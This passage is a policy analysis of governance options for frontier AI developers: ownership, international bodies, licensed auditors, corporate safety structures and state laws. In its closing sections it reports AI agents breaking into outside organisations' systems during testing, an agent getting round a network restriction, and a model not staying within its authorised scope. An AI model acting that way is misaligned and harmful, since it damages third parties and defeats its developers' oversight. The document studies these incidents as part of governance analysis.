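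The payments would also complicate the commission's work, because members who voted to hold back a lucrative model would be voting to reduce every American's payment. If the delay took 10% off the value of the fund, the loss would equal two years of payments. A state that owned half of a firm would bear half of the firm's own loss from a theft, but would have no new financial reason to care about the much larger loss to society. Any extra caution would have to come from the commissioners' votes, but shareholders normally elect directors rather than decide on releases.

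Kalash would avoid the conflict by making the holding passive. A fund separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI would own the shares, with the fund's votes capped or suspended and no promise of a bailout. This would keep the shareholder from pressuring the regulator, but it would give the public no say over safety. Kim mentions golden shares, which would let the government veto a decision that threatened public safety. A golden share can carry a veto without any claim on profits, so it would come closer to what Sanders wants from the commission without making the commission's members responsible for the dividend.

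### Four international designs

A model trained in California can harm people in Kenya, who would have no more influence over a US government commission than over OpenAI. Joint international bodies are meant to give more countries a say. The table compares the main designs. Where a design would copy CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the table uses that body's rules.

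| Body | Members | Weights and compute | Voting | Funding | Existing companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN-like laboratory | Willing states, perhaps without the US | The laboratory holds its own | One vote per state | Member states | Suppliers or competitors |
| IAEA-like inspectorate | As many states as possible | Developers keep both | One vote per state in the general conference | Member states | Stay private and admit inspectors |
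| Single multinational developer | States that stop other frontier training | The developer holds everything at the frontier | Unsettled | Member states, perhaps with investors | Join it or build smaller models |
| US-led allied partnership | The US, allied democracies and companies | A joint cluster in the US, with copies possibly going abroad | The US decides after consulting | Governments, companies and investors | Partners first, absorbed later |

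European countries founded CERN because particle accelerators had become too expensive for universities and then for small states, and the cost of frontier training has risen in a similar way. Belfield reports that in 2024 the European Commission was considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, with CERN as its inspiration. He sketches a laboratory without the United States, in which the Netherlands and East Asia would supply the chip industry, Britain and Canada the researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia the electricity. He doubts that it would happen, mainly because the East Asian members rely on America for their defence. The comparison with CERN is also weak on security. CERN can admit rivals because particle physics has few military uses, but a frontier laboratory that admitted them would make it easier for them to steal the weights.

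Belfield's proposed inspectorate, the International AI Agency, would set standards, check companies and data centres, and help poorer countries get access to AI, but it would own neither models nor chips. States would have a reason to join if chip-producing countries sold the newest chips only to members in good standing. Critics reply that governments do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons in 1957. Belfield hopes that testing will supply the missing evidence. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, which would need some form of inspection to be credible. An inspectorate would let public authorities know what the companies are doing, but it would leave the companies as dependent on revenue as before.

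A single multinational developer would remove the commercial race among its members and leave one set of frontier weights to protect. It would need inspectors, because its members must know that nobody is training a rival model in secret. Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable, so any single developer he would accept would be Western and have a Chinese competitor. Some of the pressure to hurry would therefore remain.

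### An allied partnership, from founding to first release

Belfield prefers a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. His candidates include Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, along with Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic. The closest precedent is the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin builds it, and allied governments fall into three tiers according to how much they pay. A government's tier determines how much technology it receives and how soon.

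The founders would first agree on the funding, the private partners and the site. Governments would probably borrow their contributions, and companies and large investors would invest in expectation of a return. Other customers would already have ordered the current generation of chips, so the partnership would commit to buying the next generation before it existed. The cluster would be in the United States, and US security agencies would vet the staff and guard the site.

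Before training began, the partners would receive a risk assessment, along with details of the run's planned length, computing power and data. Testing would continue during and after the run. Elsewhere in the paper, Belfield describes chips that start a large job only when every party has approved it cryptographically. If the partnership used these chips, each ally could block a training run. However, he does not include them in his plan for the partnership, and he expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying and consulting the others.

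Suppose the finished model is as good at finding software flaws as Mythos Preview was. The US government wants to release it, but France and Japan want another six months to patch their systems. Under a consensus rule, either country could stop the release. Under a simple majority, they would need three more of the nine votes, and if votes were weighted by contribution, the United States might win alone. Belfield expects none of these rules to be adopted because he thinks they all risk gridlock or an American defeat. Under the arrangement he does expect, France and Japan could argue against the release or leave the project.

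The allies' threat to leave would be stronger before the training run than after it, when their money is spent and the weights are in the United States. After the run, they could withhold only their help with the next model. That would matter a good deal if the Netherlands or Taiwan did it, because the chip supply depends on their companies, but much less if Australia did. The allies would therefore do well to settle the conditions for release before they pay. Deadlock would also do less harm over a release than over a withdrawal, because failing to agree on a withdrawal leaves a dangerous model in use.

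If the release goes ahead, the partnership could keep the weights on its own cluster and let users in member countries send requests to the model. Or it could transfer copies to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access. Copies would give the allies more independence and faster service, but the weights could then be stolen from more places. If nine countries held copies instead of five firms, the chance of at least one theft in the earlier example would rise from about 9.6% to about 17%. Belfield would have the international inspectorate monitor the transfers and the licensed bodies.

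If the pilot succeeded, the partnership would buy the next generation of chips and repeat the process every year or two. It would bring in the remaining developers by getting first, and perhaps eventually exclusive, claim on the newest chips. Nobody would have to ban private frontier training, because companies outside the partnership would have last year's hardware. Belfield ranks this partnership above private and national projects for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, low rivalry and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his judgement, and the legitimacy ranking assumes that consultation without a vote would satisfy the allies.

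### Pay, speed, cost and legal power

Lockwood regards staff as the largest obstacle. He rejects the Vanderbilt report's hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff", saying there is no such thing in AI. Much of the pay at AI companies comes in shares, which a fully nationalised company could not offer. Strict security would put off more people. Belfield describes government sites with windowless rooms and no personal phones, where staff answer questions about their finances, sex lives and drug use and may need permission to travel. Many sites also require citizenship. The arrangement at the Energy Department's laboratories, where contractors employ the scientists and the government owns the machines, might partly solve this. Some researchers might prefer a public employer. According to Ya Libnan, many at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that nobody can safely release their companies' most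 powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones.

A public developer would probably be slow. The allied partnership would miss a generation of chips before it started, while Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 within 2026. Slowness might be an advantage for a body whose purpose is caution. Amodei himself has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next, and Anthropic delayed one training run by six weeks. But a slow public developer would not restrain private ones, so the case for it depends on some power to hold them back, such as Belfield's claim on the chips.

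Buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) put Anthropic's valuation in June at $965 billion. Adding OpenAI's $852 billion brings the total to $1.8 trillion. Anthropic has since gone public at about $1.5 trillion, if Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile blog post, has the figure right. Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion for half of the industry implies $14 trillion for all of it. Confiscating the companies would avoid paying this but pass the loss to shareholders. Belfield notes that technology companies make up around a third of the value of the S&P 500, and he doubts that any American government would risk a crash.

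The legal obstacles are also serious. Belfield points out that the Defense Production Act mainly lets the government put its orders first, which falls well short of Ackerman's confiscation. The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Sanders relies on the power to tax, so that the government receives shares without buying them, but the companies would surely argue in court that a 50% levy on stock amounts to a seizure. His bill has virtually no chance of passing, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. The government can issue an export directive with just a letter, which helps explain why gradual control has gone further than any of the plans for ownership.

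## The case for private bodies working under public licence

Under a licensing scheme, companies keep their models and compute, and private specialists licensed by a public authority check whether the companies handle them safely. The authority can revoke the licence of a checker that does the job badly. Supporters hope to combine the strengths of company control and public ownership. Companies know the most about their models but have a reason to play down bad results. Governments have legal authority but struggle to hire engineers, whereas a private checker can pay industry salaries. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired hackers under controlled terms, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so they could probably do the same for safety checkers.

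### Regulatory markets and Ball's certifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out an early version of this model in their paper *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would license several private regulators for the same industry and hold them to goals it set. Each company would have to choose a regulator, but could compare regulators on cost and efficiency and switch between them. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to produce new methods of regulation, including some that use AI.

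The American policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, turned the idea into a detailed scheme and made joining it voluntary. It would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission of senior officials and outside experts. The commission licenses private certifiers that have the technical skill and are independent of the industry.
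2. Each certifier publishes its own standards for safety and security.
3. A developer that wants to join picks a certifier, which audits it once a year.
4. While the developer holds a certificate, nobody can sue it under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The certifier can withdraw the certificate if the developer breaks the standards. A developer that acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence loses the protection anyway.
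6. The commission audits the certifiers and renews their licences. If a certifier has been negligent, for instance by ignoring a client's breaches, the commission can revoke its licence, and all of its clients lose their protection.

Ball proposes certifying whole companies because developers change their models almost weekly, and because a legal threshold that describes today's frontier will soon catch much smaller firms. The commission would have no general power to write rules, and he hopes this would keep officials from adding requirements unrelated to safety. He wants several certifiers so that they can specialise, and one might, for example, write standards for open-weight models.

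### What the protection from lawsuits would cost

Ball compares AI developers to telephone companies. If a fraudster phones thousands of people, the victims cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks AI will become a similar general platform. He expects that, without a new law, judges and juries with no expertise will write the first real safety standards in whichever cases happen to reach them. He also notes that victims receive only about half of the money from American tort cases. Developers would still be liable for their own conduct, including for a model that escapes during testing and defrauds strangers. Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the break-in of July 2026.

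The comparison with telephones is imperfect because an AI model may write the fraudster's script, while a phone company only carries the call. OpenAI and Anthropic can prevent some of this misuse by monitoring requests and refusing dangerous ones. How well they do this depends partly on how much they spend, and the prospect of a lawsuit is one reason to spend more.

The hypothetical firm in the earlier security example shows roughly how large this effect could be, if we read its figures as the chance and cost of misuse by a customer instead of theft. In that example, a one-in-ten chance that a court would trace the harm raised the firm's spending from $230 million to about $294 million and roughly halved the risk. A certifier would have to require about $64 million of additional safeguards to make up for the lost threat of lawsuits, and only spending beyond that would make the public safer.

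Ball is open to weaker forms of protection. The protection could end above a certain number of deaths or, say, $500 million of property damage, or it could become a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. A $500 million limit would leave developers open to lawsuits over the largest disasters, for which the incentive to be careful matters most. It would also make the voluntary scheme less attractive to the developers it most needs.

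### What auditors would need to see

Ball is also one of Brundage's many co-authors on *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper that proposes audits of four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

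Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a starting point for all frontier developers, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation. At the higher levels, they take even less for granted, and at level 4 they can rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

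Auditors would get more access at higher levels. Depending on the audit, they could examine the model's internals, its training process, and records of how the company allocates compute and makes decisions, and they could interview staff. Some auditors might read the most sensitive material only on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system might summarise it for them. Working on site helps prevent proliferation as well as protect trade secrets, because an auditor with its own copy of the weights would give thieves another place to steal them from.

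Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so an audit today cannot rule out that a determined developer has deceived its auditor. A certificate would still be useful, but mainly as assurance against carelessness and disorganisation. Ball's annual audit would also be too slow on its own for a developer that releases several new models a year. Brundage and colleagues want a finding to lapse automatically once its assumptions stop holding, and want major releases and serious incidents to trigger new reviews.

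The paper relies less on protection from lawsuits than Ball's does. Governments could require audits before buying AI systems, and could decide which AI risks insurers may exclude. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would supervise the profession, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of listed American companies. Government would have the final say on its standards, and it could take away an auditor's accreditation.

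### What California and Illinois have enacted

California's legislature considered a scheme close to Ball's, then removed its main incentive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave developers civil immunity for harm from models certified by a private body that the state's attorney general would designate. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. The act that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither protection. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit.

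Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations". It must also write procedures for suspending or removing them, taking into account conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and cybersecurity lapses. Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations. An organisation may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

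Newsom signed a companion act, AB 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with California law must be on a public register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version also barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature's digest of the final act mentions no such bar. Auditors could therefore still have an incentive to write favourable reports on companies they hope to work for.

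Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) finds the rest of the act very similar to the laws of California and New York. The act takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's register may not open until a year after the Illinois audit requirement starts.

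The two states have thus enacted different halves of a licensing system. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor, while California will vet auditors but won't require anyone to use them. Illinois also lets each developer write the safety framework it must follow, so a company could pass an audit by faithfully carrying out a weak plan. Ball's certifiers would avoid this problem by writing the standards themselves.

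### Europe and Washington

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as some American companies have, commit to having independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. A developer can skip this if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed assessment, or if the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception is understandable while the profession is so small, but it weakens a company's incentive to search hard.

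The US Congress has not passed a federal audit law, but on 4 June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). The draft would require third-party audits and override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). If Congress passed such a law before 2028, it could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one took place. The six companies' commitments under the White House Accord are voluntary, so the Accord adds no legal duty.

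CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that the strictest state bills have failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. If Congress follows the same pattern, federal audits will probably resemble what the leading developers already accept.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's federal plans

Two of those developers published their own proposals in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress adopt the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws, including annual audits, and override state laws on the same risks. CAISI would certify private assessors, who would periodically examine the most capable developers' internal models, security and progress towards self-improving AI. The most capable models would also need a CAISI evaluation before release.

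OpenAI's proposal would not let CAISI block a release. CAISI could recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to make them and publish its response. If CAISI missed its deadline because it was short of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would remain liable for severe harm, with no blanket protection from lawsuits.

Dario Amodei went further eight days later in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, and for government power to block dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. Both accusations may be partly true,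 but neither is evidence about whether the rules would work.

*Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes rules for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Each company would have to publish a report on its catastrophic risks every six months and engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would receive the unredacted report, access to the company's most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review stating whether it agreed with the company's conclusions.

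A government agency could act if the company had not published the required documents, if the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could fine the company, prohibit further releases until the company corrected the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic also offers options for limiting the agency, such as making it go to court first or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. If Congress chose the second option, a lenient evaluator could prevent the government from blocking a dangerous model, provided the company had published the required documents and the evaluator appeared qualified.

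| Scheme | Who appoints the checker | Who pays | What the checker examines | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | The developer, from licensed certifiers | The developer | Compliance with the certifier's standards | The certifier; the commission can investigate | Loss of protection from lawsuits |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer, at market rates | Controls needed to comply with state law | The developer receives the report | No new penalty for the developer; a bad auditor can lose its status |
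| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Compliance with the act | The act sets rules for reporting and publication | Penalties for breaking the act |
| OpenAI's plan | The developer for audits; CAISI certifies technical assessors | The developer for audits; CAISI could support new assessors | Compliance, security and progress towards self-improving AI | CAISI receives the technical findings | Penalties for breaking the rules, but no power to block a release |
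| Anthropic's plan | The developer, or an agency at random | The developer, a common fund or the government | Four catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them | The public can read the evaluator's review | Fines, bans on new releases, limits on existing models |

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects to the timing of OpenAI's plan. Congress could override state laws in a day, but it would take years to build a profession of certified assessors and agree on ways to measure loss of control or self-improvement. Passing everything at once might therefore remove working state laws before the federal system could replace them. Khan also warns that audit costs could make it harder for start-ups to reach the frontier.

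Khan's other main objection is that if a mandatory evaluation lapses when CAISI misses the deadline, Congress could weaken it just by cutting CAISI's budget. Anthropic's plan avoids this problem by requiring the developer to hire a private evaluator and by letting the agency act if the evaluator had too little time.

### Would certifiers compete by being lenient?

Certifiers that depend on developers for income have a reason to be lenient, and developers that can choose their certifier have a reason to pick the most lenient one. Ball's reply is the collective penalty, under which all of a certifier's clients can lose their protection after one client's disaster. He thinks careful companies would avoid a certifier with a reputation for leniency because they would not want their protection to depend on its other clients.

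Whether the penalty is large enough depends on the numbers. Suppose a lenient certifier has n clients, and each has a chance r per year of causing a disaster that exposes the certifier. If the commission then revokes the licence with probability q, and losing protection costs a client V, the expected cost of choosing the lenient certifier is

q · [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ] · V

A company will still choose it if doing so saves more than that in fees, delays and safeguards. As an invented example, let r be 1%, V be $1 billion and the saving be $50 million a year, and assume the commission always revokes (q = 1).

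| Clients of the lenient certifier | Chance of revocation in a year | Expected cost to each client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $10 million |
| 5 | 4.9% | $49 million |
| 10 | 9.6% | $96 million |

The penalty becomes stronger as more companies choose the lenient certifier, as Ball intends. But Khan counts only about five frontier developers, and with five clients the expected cost is still slightly below the saving. The commission might also hesitate to revoke the licence if this would remove protection from the entire American industry at once. If it revoked the licence only half the time, the expected cost would fall to about $25 million, well below the saving. A company that could quickly get a certificate elsewhere would lose much less than $1 billion. The regular audits Ball proposes would help, since the commission could catch a lax certifier before anything went wrong.

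Other proposals aim to reduce developers' influence over the bodies that check them. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, full disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Ball suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies and keeping people who recently worked in the industry off certifiers' boards. California's ban on fees that depend on the result removes the most direct way to buy a favourable one, but a company can still hire a different auditor the next year.

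Anthropic proposes the strongest remedy for evaluators' incentive to please the developers they assess. A government agency would rate evaluators, for instance on the quality of their public reasoning, and could assign the best ones to developers at random. A common industry fund could pay them. An evaluator would then gain nothing by pleasing a particular company, unless it hoped to sell that company other services.

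Random assignment conflicts with the original idea of a regulatory market, in which private regulators improve because companies can leave them. Under Anthropic's version, evaluators would compete for the agency's good opinion instead. This is probably safer, but the agency would need staff who can tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one. The shortage of such people in government was a main reason for using private bodies.

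If the government must hire these experts anyway, it could have them examine the developers directly. Khan thinks that, with so few companies to cover, this might be quicker and more independent than building a private profession. Anthropic also accepts that a government evaluator could eventually supplement or replace private ones.

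## Whether companies keep safety commitments that cost them money

Auditors and government evaluators can find a problem, but under many of the schemes above the developer decides what to do about it. Companies have tried to win public trust in those decisions by publishing rules in advance about when they will stop, and by giving some power over the company to people who do not share in its profits. These commitments are easy to keep when the company has nothing to lose, so the best evidence comes from cases in which it stood to lose sales or fall behind a rival.

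### Safety policies and public benefit status

A frontier safety policy lists dangerous capabilities and sets a threshold for each. The company promises to add safeguards or hold a model back if it crosses a threshold. OpenAI was applying such a policy when it gave Astra a Critical rating for cybersecurity. Each company writes its own policy, runs the tests and judges the results. Even under a law like Illinois's, which holds developers to their own policies, a company can reduce its obligations by rewriting its policy.

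Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under a revised policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). There is a reasonable argument for this, since a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But the exception applies when the race is close, which is when the commercial pressure to continue is strongest, and Anthropic itself judges the size of its lead.

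No court or regulator had to approve the change. Anthropic still showed caution six weeks later, when it kept Mythos Preview off general sale. The policy's wording seems to have mattered less than managers' view of the particular model.

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic has warned investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose. A shareholder who sued over a cautious decision would therefore have a weak case.

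The public gets much less from this legal form. Only shareholders could sue an ordinary public benefit corporation for grossly disregarding its mission, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the restructuring. Shareholders normally also elect the directors, so they can choose people who give the public purpose little weight. Both companies therefore gave a separate body some power over the board.

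### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust has five members with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that their power over the board was to grow until they chose a majority of its directors. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the Trust held a share that elects four of the seven directors. Another share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) points out that public shareholders cannot outvote either the Trust or the co-founders.

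The trustees enforce the arrangement by electing and removing directors, but they cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. If they thought a model too dangerous to sell, they would have to persuade their four directors to overrule him, or replace them with people who would. This power is a serious threat to a chief executive who is careless for years, but using it may take too long to stop a single launch.

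The founders have more influence over the Trust than outside investors do. Under the original rules, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The required majority was to rise as the technology grew more powerful. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post by the blogger thezvi on the registration statement for the share sale, concludes that the founders and employees together can still overrule the Trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq rules would normally require an independent committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls the board.

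The Trust therefore protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors much better than from its founders. This will change if most of the founders leave. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days, and their special share and the employees' shares lapse when the transition ends. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that, but thinks it looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

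Investors also have influence that does not depend on votes. Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion and rent huge amounts of computing power to the company. Employees own shares too, and some could sell some of theirs from the first day of trading. They would lose money if delaying a model lowered the share price.

### The OpenAI Foundation

Employees who hold shares can help reverse a board's decision, as happened at OpenAI. In November 2023 the directors of its controlling nonprofit, who had no duty to increase profits, dismissed Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that he returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they needed the staff and the money to keep the company running.

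OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated changes and agreed in October 2025 not to object. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) lets the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoint and remove the operating company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A Foundation committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's safety policy would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings as an observer but cannot be a director of the company.

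This agreement is much easier for outsiders to enforce than Anthropic's Trust. The Foundation must give the California attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission, a change of control or the loss of its right to appoint directors. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

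Investors can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% of the shares in 2025. If it voted them against a removal, the investors would need about 90% of the remaining shares, so they could hardly take over the board that way.

A more serious weakness is that the Foundation and the company share most of their directors. Not For Private Gain found in November 2025 that all but one of the directors sat on both boards, and that the agreement required only two to serve on the Foundation's board alone within a year. Most of the Foundation's directors could therefore be reviewing decisions they had made as company directors. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed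 its values on the business.

The Foundation also has a financial interest in growth. Its stake was worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed. A delay of a few weeks would hardly affect the company's chance of meeting a 15-year target, but a halt of several years might reduce it.

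### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

By July 2024, 16 companies had made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, such as testing models and protecting weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met the requirement. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

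| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% each |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13.3% |

A zero means that the researchers found no public proof, so a company could keep a commitment and still score zero. This matters most for weight security, where publishing details could help thieves. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on it. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the lower figure must be right. The other five companies each scored at most two out of three points, so together they had at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8%.

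Some of the high scores are too generous. Watermarking has the highest average, 92.2%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models received the points automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for a helpful step even when they were doing something else that undermined it.

Still, the results are consistent with companies keeping the commitments that suit their business. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only two met the standard for sharing non-public information with the government, and only two showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. OpenAI, the top scorer, failed that last indicator. The study can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments, and few of its indicators would have required them to give up a sale.

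### The Hugging Face breach and California's lawsuit

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 happened during one of OpenAI's own tests. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A threshold that governs release does not protect against harm a model does while its developer is still testing it. Preventing the breach would have required OpenAI to spend money and research time.

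After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. It published the findings while preparing to sell shares to the public, when bad news could cost it money. This is evidence that companies can be trusted to report their failures, though Anthropic searched only after a rival had admitted a similar one.

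California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. His office alleges at least 80 incidents, including a breach, and blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. No court has yet tested these allegations.

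OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. OpenAI had earlier called the breach a "warning shot" and promised to spend significantly more on stopping such behaviour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

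The suit names both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, whose control Bonta had accepted as a safeguard about a year earlier. He did not need that special structure to sue, because he could bring the reported claims, public nuisance and unfair business practices, against a developer with no foundation. The structure's regular meetings may have given him more information.

Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Losing the profits would be a weak deterrent on its own. If a company gains $100 million by skipping a safeguard, and a court takes the money back half the time, the company still gains $50 million on average. The order to change its practices could cost OpenAI more, because it would apply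 to every later model.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

Both companies also stopped work they wanted to do. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

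| What the company stopped | What came before | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: training of its latest models for deployment, and its largest planned run | The Hugging Face breach | Two weeks; the largest run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August: outside cyber evaluations and some riskier training | Its models' break-ins during tests | Several weeks for the training |
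| OpenAI, September: other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | An agent in training got round a network restriction on 20 September | Until OpenAI was confident of additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, September: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Shelved, while GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale |

None of these followed a public government order, but OpenAI was under pressure. The August pause came after the breach became public, and that month 15 states demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Some press reports linked the September pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A company in that position may pause to calm officials as well as to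 fix the problem.

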